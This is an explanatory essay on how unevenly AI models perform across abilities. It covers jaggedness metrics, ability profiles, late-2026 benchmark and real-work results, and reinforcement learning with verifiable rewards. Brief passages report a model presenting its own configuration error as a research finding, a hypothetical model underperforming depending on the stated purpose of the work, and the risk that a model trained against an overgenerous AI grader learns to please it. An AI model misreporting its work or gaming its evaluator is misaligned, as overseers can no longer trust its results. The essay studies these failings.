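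A more basic problem is that strict averages depend on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 got 6 points out of 10 for hearing, but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the skills within each ability, hearing falls from 60 per cent to almost nothing, and on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 to 19 per cent. A deaf person might also score zero for hearing, and so zero overall, but nobody would conclude that the person had no general intelligence.

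Each exponent amounts to an assumption about how far one ability can make up for the lack of another, and that varies from task to task. A system without long-term memory can still check a proof, but it can't run a project for six months without help. No single exponent is right for both tasks, which is a good reason to publish profiles.

### The jaggedness index

A profile can be high or low, and it can also be smooth or uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a number for the unevenness alone. For each task *i* they take the model's score *xᵢ*, the average human score *μᵢ*, and the standard deviation *σᵢ*, which measures how widely people's scores are spread. The model's distance from people is then

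*zᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*

A *z* of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the human average. Any value beyond a limit *C*, such as 3, is cut back to the limit, so that 8 becomes 3 and −5 becomes −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these clipped values *z*′ over all *N* tasks:

*J* = √( Σ (*zᵢ*′ − *z̄*′)² / *N* )

where *z̄*′ is their average. If a model is equally far above or below people at everything, *J* is 0. A program that is hopeless at every task therefore counts as perfectly smooth, and the index makes sense only next to the average.

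Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's Gemini models. The mathematics test is AIME 2025, a 15-question American school competition on which people average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The visual test is ARC-AGI-1, on which people average 64.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 22.8.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 13.20 | 14.25 |
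| Visual reasoning score | 41% | 75% |
| *z* for mathematics | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| *z* for visual reasoning | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average *z* | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two *z* values. It fell by 0.6 because visual reasoning improved much more than mathematics.

Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks can't establish a trend. The tests' maximum scores also push the index down. Full marks in mathematics, 15 out of 15, give a *z* of 2.50, and a perfect visual score gives 1.57. A model with full marks on both would have an index of 0.47, however much better it was at mathematics than at anything visual. Models are therefore bound to look smoother as they approach full marks on these two tests.

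Other data can give the opposite result. Across the ten abilities in the AGI score, also marked out of 100, the standard deviation is 27 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-5. The newer model is more uneven by that measure, but the comparison is rough because those scores are not divided by the human spread.

Clipping creates a similar problem, because it can make the index fall when the gap between abilities grows. Suppose a model has a *z* of 4 in mathematics and 0 in visual reasoning. With a limit of 3, its index is 1.5. If its successor reaches 10 and 1, the gap grows from 4 to 9, but the index falls to 1.0. Some limit is hard to avoid, because a task that no person can do at all has a human standard deviation of zero, which would make *z* infinite. But the index misses any gains above the limit, and recent models have made some of their most remarkable progress in their strongest areas.

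The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics average comes from teenagers who qualified for the competition, a much more select group than the people who set the visual average. Suppose that adults in general would average 1 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both Gemini models would be more than eight standard deviations above that average, clipping would reduce both scores to 3, and the indexes would be 2.01 and 1.26. The direction of change is the same, but both models look considerably more uneven.

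### Inferring abilities from thousands of answers

A benchmark score describes how a model did on those questions, and most questions need several abilities at once. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues tried to infer those abilities from the answers. They compare the task to judging a high jumper, where knowing that an athlete cleared 85 per cent of the bars is not much use without knowing how high the bars were.

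The team began with 18 abilities and wrote a scale for each, from 0 (the question does not need this ability) to 5 (it needs a very high level). Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, then rated each question from 22 existing benchmarks on all 18 scales. The two models' ratings did not agree for attention or for remembering to do things later, so the team dropped those abilities. It merged the remaining 16 into eight because some abilities nearly always appeared together, so their effects could not be separated. The final set had 19,535 questions.

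The statistical model compares a system's level *c* in each ability with the level *D* that the question demands. If a question needs *K* abilities, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*q*)), where

*q* = *α* − ln( Σ *e*^(−(*c* − *D*)) / *K* )

The sum runs over the abilities the question requires, and *α* is a constant shared by all the systems. The formula gives most weight to the weakest relevant ability. Suppose *α* is 0, a question requires level 2 in both language and planning, and a system has level 4 in language and level 2 in planning. Its chance of success is 64 per cent. Raising its language level to 6 would increase that to only 66 per cent, while raising its planning level to 4 would increase it to 88 per cent.

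The real calculation works backward from which questions a system got right to the ability levels that best explain those results. Prunty and colleagues first tested it on 20 simulated systems whose levels they already knew, and the estimated pattern of strengths and weaknesses had a correlation of 0.92 with the true one. But the simulated systems followed the formula that the method is based on, so this test can't show that real systems do.

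They then profiled six models: three versions of Gemini, and GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini from OpenAI.

| Ability | Average level | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts | 5.59 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65% |
| Language | 4.02 | 59% |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.70 | 59% |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 56% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57% |
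| Reasoning about causes and uses of things | 1.22 | 57% |
| Keeping track of unseen objects | 0.29 | 46% |

The six profiles had very similar shapes, and scores varied much more across abilities than across models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best scored 2.37. It had little advantage in knowledge or language.

The levels in the table vary far more than the accuracies. Language and knowledge of facts have the same accuracy but levels of 4.02 and 5.59, because nearly every question needs both and the statistical model has to estimate which one caused a failure. The three lowest abilities were also the hardest to separate from the others, so the broad contrast between knowledge and language on one side and planning and objects on the other is more trustworthy than the exact order. No question was rated as high as 5 on any of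 the eight merged abilities, so the 5.59 for knowledge is above the range the questions could test directly.

A bigger limitation is that no people took the test. Prunty and colleagues had in mind roughly how many adults could manage each level, but they don't claim that the levels match the population, and they don't treat level 4 in one ability as equivalent to level 4 in another. So the table alone can't show which of these abilities are above or below the human average. The questions were also mostly text, the models had no tools, and none of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026.

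In the second half of the study, the team asked 410 employees which abilities their work required. People in very different jobs named much the same ones: planning, several kinds of memory, and language. When the team matched the six models to 18 kinds of work, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in every kind, so a single overall score would have been nearly as useful as the full profiles for choosing among these models.

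### People are uneven too

The jaggedness index compares a model with an average over many people, which is smooth by definition because its *z* is 0 on every task. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that individual people are not smooth, but they don't calculate how jagged a typical person would be.

For a rough estimate, suppose that people's scores on two tests follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. The gap between a person's two *z* values then has a standard deviation of 1, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is about 0.8. The index is half the gap, so people's average index would be about 0.4. About one person in 14 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, which puts that model within the ordinary human range on these two tasks. Only about one in 400 would be as uneven as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A lower correlation would make people more uneven and the models less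 unusual.

That comparison would be more useful if it covered many tasks and real people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a similar comparison, in which AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. A system's score for each of ten faculties would be the percentage of the sample that it beats. The same data would show how uneven the people's abilities were. So far, though, the paper includes profiles only for imaginary systems. Percentiles also have a ceiling, so a system that just beats everyone in the sample would get the same score as one that is vastly better.

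### The choice of tasks

A model's profile depends heavily on which abilities a test includes, as the two lists of ten show. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics make up 30 per cent of the AGI score, and GPT-5 got 29 of those 30 points. The Google DeepMind list has no separate faculty for any of the three. It mostly treats knowledge as part of memory and mathematics as part of problem solving, and it includes attention, self-monitoring, social cognition and the control of one's own behaviour as faculties. A model with GPT-5's strengths could therefore have a very different profile on the second list.

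Measuring practical skills gives yet another picture of a model's abilities. Morris and colleagues point out that these skills are easier for users to interpret than mental faculties, but too numerous to test. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, lists 232 work activities, and ESCO, its European counterpart, has about 14,000 skills. The choice of which skills to test can make a model look more or less uneven.

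*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why the choice of tasks can change the result so much. It places all tasks along a line, with randomly scattered points where the AI has the right answer. Between two points, the AI estimates the answer from those points, while the right answer follows a random walk. The error is therefore small near a point and largest in the middle of a gap, where the typical error doubles if the gap is four times as long. Users can't see where the points are. If testers take their questions from published exams, where training data is plentiful, they will mostly sample near the points, while someone with an unusual job may work in the gaps.

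The line is a simplification, but it explains how a benchmark result and a user's different impression of the same model can both be accurate. Morris and colleagues suggest measuring the ability profile users experience as well as the one benchmarks show. A large difference between the two might mean that the benchmarks leave out important work, or that users don't know how to get the best from the model.

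### Ability and performance

Ability has to be inferred from test performance. Psychologists have long experience of which inferences are safe for people, but the same questions may measure something else in machines. For example, a common test of whether someone understands false beliefs is a story in which a character doesn't know that an object has moved. A language model may have read hundreds of such stories in training and just continue the pattern, in which case its score doesn't show how it would handle a new situation. *A Definition of AGI* recommends rewording questions or using similar but distinct ones to detect this.

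A poor test can also make a system look weaker than it is. The wording or format of a question may cause failures unrelated to the ability being tested, so *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing each faculty in several formats. The result also depends on what counts as the system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, depending on the harness.

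Researchers disagree about whether such help should count. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and search tools as workarounds that can disguise a missing memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use and because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. It acknowledges that this is a little like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. People deciding whether to use a system need to know what it can do with its tools, but finding out what the network has learned requires testing it without them.

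A model may also perform below its ability even when it has all the tools it needs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and recommends testing both. Suppose a model completes 60 per cent of a thousand coding tasks when told the code is for a hospital, but only 40 per cent of the same tasks when told it is for a weapons factory.

Because the tasks are identical, a lack of coding skill can't explain the difference. The model may be less willing to do the second kind of work, or the description may have confused it. A tester who saw only the lower score would have no reason to suspect either, unless the model openly refused.

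Therefore, if the model has not seen the answer before, a correct answer is better evidence of ability than a wrong answer is of inability. Testers can reduce the problem by presenting the same task in several ways and treating the best result as a minimum for the model's ability. In the coding example, that minimum is 60 per cent.

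## Where do the strongest systems of late 2026 exceed people, and where do they fall short?

Nobody has yet given the latest models and a representative sample of adults the same broad set of tasks, so we have to compare them one area at a time, using a different human standard in each. For example, a model can be compared with everyone who has ever tried to solve a mathematical problem, but in freelance work it is compared with the one professional a client paid.

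### Mathematics

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, when OpenAI released it in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 87.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0 per cent for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no score for people. Problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve allow a better comparison:

| 2026 | Question | Before | After |
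|---|---|---|---|
| August | What share of the zeta function's zeros must lie on a certain line? | at least 41.6% | at least 67.2% |
| September | How close together do pairs of primes keep occurring, however far one counts? | within 240 | within 186 |
| September | Can the standard equations for moving fluids break down? | unknown | yes |
| 20 November | Do all the zeta function's zeros lie on that line (the Riemann hypothesis)? | unknown since 1859 | yes |
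| 2 December | Does every operator of a certain kind have an invariant subspace? | unknown for decades | no |

The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, all lie on a single line, except for some that mathematicians already understood. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when an employee asked it to, but that an unreleased research version of Claude raised the share of the remaining zeros proven to lie on the line to 67.2 per cent. Just over three months later, Levent Alpöge and Claude had a proof for all of them.

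MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the groups behind the proof language Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their statement of "full confidence" in it. But because Alpöge chose the approach, the proof shows that a mathematician with Claude outdid every mathematician without it, and doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone.

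The invariant subspace problem is better evidence about a model working by itself. An operator here moves all the points of an infinite-dimensional space in a regular way. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator maps some smaller part of the space into itself, as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. An internal Anthropic model built an operator that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that the model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it.

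An internal OpenAI model settled the question about fluids, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, carried a million-dollar prize. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* mentions rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins, and OpenAI has denied all the allegations. GPT-6 Astra contributed to the result on pairs of primes by helping improve a bound that the mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered from 246 to 240.

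The table shows that the models can now go beyond what the whole profession had achieved. It can't show how often they succeed, because companies have more reason to announce the problems their models solve than the ones they don't.

### Software

Large rewrites are the clearest case of AI outpacing people in software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of that work estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026).

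The best models still fail fairly often at other engineering tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 74.1 per cent on DeepSWE, and 63.9 per cent on OpenAI's own set of database migrations. OpenAI does not report how human engineers do on the same tasks, so we can't tell from these scores whether Astra is better or worse than they are. But Astra failed more than a third of the database migrations, so someone needs to check its work.

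### Using a computer

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a desktop computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. The test gives partial credit, so Astra may have completed far fewer than 72.6 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI ran only the tasks that work without internet access, and its timings come from a simulation.

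On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can point to the right button or menu in a screenshot, Astra scored 92.7 per cent without tools, compared with 76.9 for Sol. OpenAI also says that Astra can do many time-consuming personal tasks faster than the user can, but its evidence is a set of demonstrations with edited clips, and it gives no scores or times for people doing the same tasks. Astra is clearly better than earlier models at this kind of work, but it is not yet known whether it is better than an office worker.

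### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents with freelancers on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder, a news site about AI, puts the projects' combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. People judge whether each agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered for the same brief, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which it is.

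In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 automated about 38 of the 240 projects in a test, or 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When the test came out less than a year earlier, the best agent automated 6 projects, or 2.5 per cent. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 made another large gain in November, so the current rate is probably well above 15.8 per cent.

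The agents failed despite ample resources. Each had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and Fable 5 could spend $150 per project, a quarter of the average price. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs looked crude up close. For a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model that looked nothing like the picture.

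Jobs that took the professionals longer were no harder for the models. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours. But in July they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game to a professional standard, although a skilled person can do either quickly.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and Epoch AI judged the work by the standard it applies to its own staff. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and on average their work met 65 per cent of the requirements. Epoch AI would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard when Hong tested them in November.

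The models were better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

Hong and her co-authors had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt. Dropping tasks that models can already do lowers the average score, so the 65 per cent slightly understates how much of Epoch AI's work the models can do.

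TechRepublic points out in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of professional work, out of the launch. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Opus 5.5 still beats the newer Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a version in which a judge rates the finished work. That result compares the two models but doesn't show how either would do against a professional.

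For their test, Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra's first place is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do ordinary office jobs.

### Seeing and handling things

Models can now do some visual tasks that they could not do early in 2026. In one test, a model has to read printed string quartets and reproduce the notation, and a perfect copy scores 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. Astra can also play unfamiliar puzzle games efficiently. On 96 per cent of the levels it completed with OpenAI's harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

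Practical 3D design work is harder for these systems. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models than the other systems did, but a client would still not have accepted them as finished work.

People probably have their largest lead in robotics, though language models have started to do surprisingly well at it. On RoboDojo, a model controls a simulated two-arm robot using camera images. According to Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model outperformed its leading rivals, which used the same harness, and most systems designed specifically for robots. It also improved at robot tasks on which Anthropic had never explicitly trained it, which is evidence of general capability.

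Anthropic's video shows robots under Fable 5.2's control solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. A video can't show how many attempts failed, and most adults can unscrew a bottle cap every time. A model can beat other robot-control systems and still be worse than people. A household robot would have to handle thousands of different objects in unfamiliar rooms, and neither the benchmark nor the video tests that.

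### Mollick's trial of Fable 5.2

Benchmarks usually involve tasks defined in detail. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, instead gave Fable 5.2 short, loose requests in several fields before its public launch, and published the results on 9 November 2026.

Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a games console, and it did so without problems or help. He knew of no public instructions for reprogramming the keyboard. Fable 5.2 read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and worked out how to set the colour of each key and read the knob and joystick. It then wrote six games, including one in which the player cracks a safe by turning the knob.

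He also told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a news service that would tell people who sell equipment to local governments about planned park and water projects before the governments invited bids. Fable 5.2 read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. It also set prices, wrote a marketing plan, and estimated the chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent.

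Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this plan by the end of a semester. But when Fable 5.2 began scheduling tasks and prompted him for permission to send public records requests, he told it to make only a demonstration, because he worried it would take customers' money and give them poor work. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on did not exist yet, and he did not know how well Fable 5.2 would handle sales and marketing. He suspects a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt. The trial shows that Fable 5.2 can plan a business but did not test whether it can run one for months.

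Mollick's third request was to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The original had 6,000 pages of reading, and Mollick wanted a version that was fun and taught people about poetry. Fable 5.2 built a website covering all 35 major works on the reading list, along with what Auden wrote on the blackboard and the records he played. The model had separate agents criticise every word and check claims against the sources. Mollick thinks the work would have taken people months, and neither he nor the other AI models he used as checkers found a major error.

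Fable 5.2's first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, it produced a bell-ringing game for children. When he asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about the poem, even though it had gone through all his published scholarship. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not noticed any of them itself.

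Mollick concludes that the remaining unevenness in this work is in "taste and judgment". He is unsure how much of it to blame on the model, since he may have different tastes or may have failed to explain what he wanted. Fable 5.2 does not always lack taste. When Mollick asked it for something impressive to show his readers, it made a short film that he thought was clever, playful and on a par with a human expert's work.

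One user's trial that produced six working games is good evidence that a model can do such work, but poor evidence of how often it would succeed. Mollick chose the tasks himself and did not give them to people for comparison. *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026) offers some reassurance about bias, since Eric Topol introduces Mollick there as someone who tests models independently and takes no money from AI companies. But few others can check the results. Stephen Downes, a writer on education who found Mollick's demonstration convincing, could not repeat any of it because he could not afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes at a time.

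Epoch AI's tests make it less likely that the Auden problems were only a matter of Mollick's taste or his instructions. In one test, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style and had to design a graphic. Its chart had too much information to be clear, whereas a human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. This is only one chart, from a slightly older model, but it compares the model with a person on the same task, which Mollick's trial did not do.

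### Learning on the job

Someone who ran Mollick's business for a year would get better at it. Such learning depends partly on remembering what happened earlier in a task, and the leading models have become very good at that. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent on a test of retrieving details from inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8 per cent for Sol. In Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming, Astra can also keep notes during long jobs and search its earlier work, so it can look up why a previous fix failed.

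Looking something up is different from getting better at the work. An employee whose manager has corrected three cluttered charts will usually draw a simpler fourth one without consulting any notes. Hong and colleagues found that the models were worse at some things, including picking up patterns from examples, as Fable 5.1's chart shows. Buntz describes a similar weakness in AI agents that spent six days at a time on research and struggled to use reviewers' feedback.

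### Ideas in science

Taste and judgement are hard to score, but researchers have tried to measure a related ability, coming up with ideas. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) put 155 open-ended questions from six sciences to 30 versions of 19 models. For one question, the models had to propose an experiment to detect a new fundamental force. The models were older, and included GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

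For each question, the model had to keep proposing new ideas until one failed a check, and its score was the number of valid ideas. One check converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated novelty as 1 minus the greatest similarity to any earlier idea. An idea failed if its novelty was below 0.15. Another model, o1-mini, also judged whether ideas were distinct and rated how coherently each one answered the question. An idea failed if its coherence was rated below 15 out of 100.

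The models' science scores correlated closely (0.76) with their scores on a similar test of general creativity, but the models ranked differently on the two. OpenAI's models improved a lot at general creativity while levelling off in science, whereas Anthropic's did better in science than expected from their general scores. Performance also varied by field. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but less well in nanoscience, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in neuroscience than in fundamental physics.

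Mathur and colleagues also found that the number of ideas varied more from question to question in stronger models, which had very many on some questions and few on others. Part of this increase would happen anyway as scores rise. If a weak model has between 2 and 10 ideas per question, and a stronger one has exactly three times as many on every question, the range grows from 8 ideas to 24, although the variation relative to the average stays the same.

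The differences between fields are more convincing, but the test mainly measures how long a model can avoid repeating itself. The coherence threshold of 15 out of 100 is low, and nobody tried the ideas in a laboratory. No scientists answered the questions, so the test can't show whether the models are more or less creative than people.

### The pattern across the areas

How hard a task is for people, or how long it takes them, does not determine whether these systems do it better or worse than people. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was harder by any human standard than designing a clear chart, and the time a freelance project took a professional did not predict whether an agent would succeed at it. The systems' strengths and weaknesses also don't divide neatly by occupation. Fable 5.1 can make Epoch AI's basic charts but can't design a good graphic in Epoch's style, though both tasks are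 part of the same job.

Within a job, the models are strongest when someone has stated exactly what counts as success, as with a proof that has to follow from the axioms or a rewritten program that has to behave like the old one. They are weaker when they have to work out what would be good, as in designing an enjoyable poetry course, because nobody can write down in advance everything that would make it enjoyable.

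The models also often fail to notice when their own work is poor. GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery, and Fable 5.2 did not notice that its course was dull. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and it got better results by having a second agent criticise each project and send it back. But AI evaluators can also overrate work. When the Center used an AI agent to mark the Remote Labor Index, the agent put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 per cent, while human evaluators put it at 6.25 per cent.

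Some weaknesses don't fit this pattern, because the models fall short even on tasks with a clear goal. Anyone watching can tell whether a robot has unscrewed a bottle cap, and a transcription of a melody is mostly either right or wrong, but people who do these things well still do them better than the models.

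## Why are they so strong in some places and weak in others?

A clear goal helps a model most during training, when a program can check its answers. This explains much of the strength of models in mathematics and coding, but not every weakness. Researchers have also attributed weaknesses to gaps in the training data, the long evolution of human senses, the form in which models receive text and images, parameters that stay fixed after training, and the accumulation of small errors.

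Some of the unevenness that users notice arises because a company's products run on different models. When Willison wrote about ChatGPT's voice mode, it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which placed the model in the GPT-4o era. OpenAI's paid coding agent, Codex, ran on a far stronger model. Anyone who mistook the two for a single system would have found its abilities extremely uneven.

### Answers that a program can check

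A reward is verifiable if a program can compute it by checking the answer, for example by running software against its tests. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy wrote that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a major new stage of training that year.

In one common method, GRPO, the model answers the same problem several times, say eight. Each answer earns a reward *R* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates how each answer did compared with the group:

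advantage = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* is the standard deviation of its rewards. If two of the eight answers are right, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

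Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that the method still favours correct reasoning, because sound arguments reach the right answer more often than unsound ones.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Suppose the model's chance of success on one try is *p*. The average reward is then *p*, and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) is

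*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that GRPO in effect weights each problem by the square root of this quantity, and that a related method uses the quantity itself. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the chance that *G* answers all earn the same reward as *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ. For groups of eight, the numbers are:

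| Chance of success, *p* | Variance, *p*(1 − *p*) | Chance that all eight rewards match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the two extremes of difficulty, using 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 tries. The advantages, which measure how much better or worse each try did than expected, vanished. The main remaining influence on the model was a term that keeps it close to its starting point.

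Reinforcement learning can improve a model only on tasks it already sometimes gets right, so earlier training has to bring it that far. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the stages of training are related in chess. They trained models of 5 million to a billion parameters on human games, then on worked examples, and then by reinforcement learning on puzzles, where any wrong move in the solution meant no reward. The better a model had become at predicting human games, the better it did at puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning.

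Reinforcement learning made all the models much more likely to solve a puzzle on a single try. But for all except the smallest, it barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 tries. It mostly made the models reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally, although on some hard puzzles they began making correct moves they had almost never made before.

### Two hundred tries

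Large hardware can produce thousands of tries at a problem, and a cluster can run 200 of them at once. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving the problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 per cent, so the chance that at least one is right is about 98 per cent.

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem and tries it 200 times, about four of its answers will be right. A program that checks answers will almost always find a correct one, which the user can take and training can reinforce. Without such a program, the user cannot tell which answers are right, and picking one at random succeeds 2 per cent of the time, the same as if the model had tried once.

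The tries have to be independent. A score of 2 per cent on a whole benchmark might mean that the model always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others, in which case extra tries would not help.

*Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) describes how much an AI system achieved on a task where a computer can check the results. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a computer can replay any proposed solution to check it. Healey ran a single Claude session for 14 days, with about 430 helper agents and 15,000 processor-hours of research and testing. He guided it partly by dictating to his phone and wrote no code by hand. The resulting program solved 24 levels that no program had solved before.

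The same conditions help in training. Microsoft AI (2026) reports sustained log-linear gains from reinforcement learning on its model MAI-Thinking-1, with each doubling of training improving performance by about the same amount. The model scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025, the school mathematics competition, and 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test.

In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says that an AI can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get a reward. Unscrewing a bottle cap easily meets only the reward condition. Someone or something has to screw the cap back on after each attempt, and a real robot can't make a million attempts overnight. Creating an enjoyable poetry course doesn't meet the reward condition, because no program can tell whether people will enjoy it.

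### Is the checker really what matters?

A model can sometimes improve without a checker. In majority-vote training, it answers each problem many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. That answer is often wrong, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that training on these wrong answers does little harm. Mistakes on different problems push the parameters in different directions and largely cancel, while training reinforces methods that work on many problems.

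The training runs were short and used one small Qwen model. Qwen models have also improved from rewards unrelated to correctness. According to the paper, checkers should matter most when the same error recurs across many problems. Poor taste may be such an error. If most of a model's charts are cluttered, voting would reinforce that tendency.

Karpathy thinks that almost everything can eventually become verifiable to some extent, and suggests using a panel of language models to judge writing. Those judges would need to be accurate, but the AI agent that marked the Remote Labor Index put GPT-5.5's automation rate at almost three times the human evaluators' figure. A model trained on marks like those would learn to produce work that the agent marks highly, even if the work is poor.

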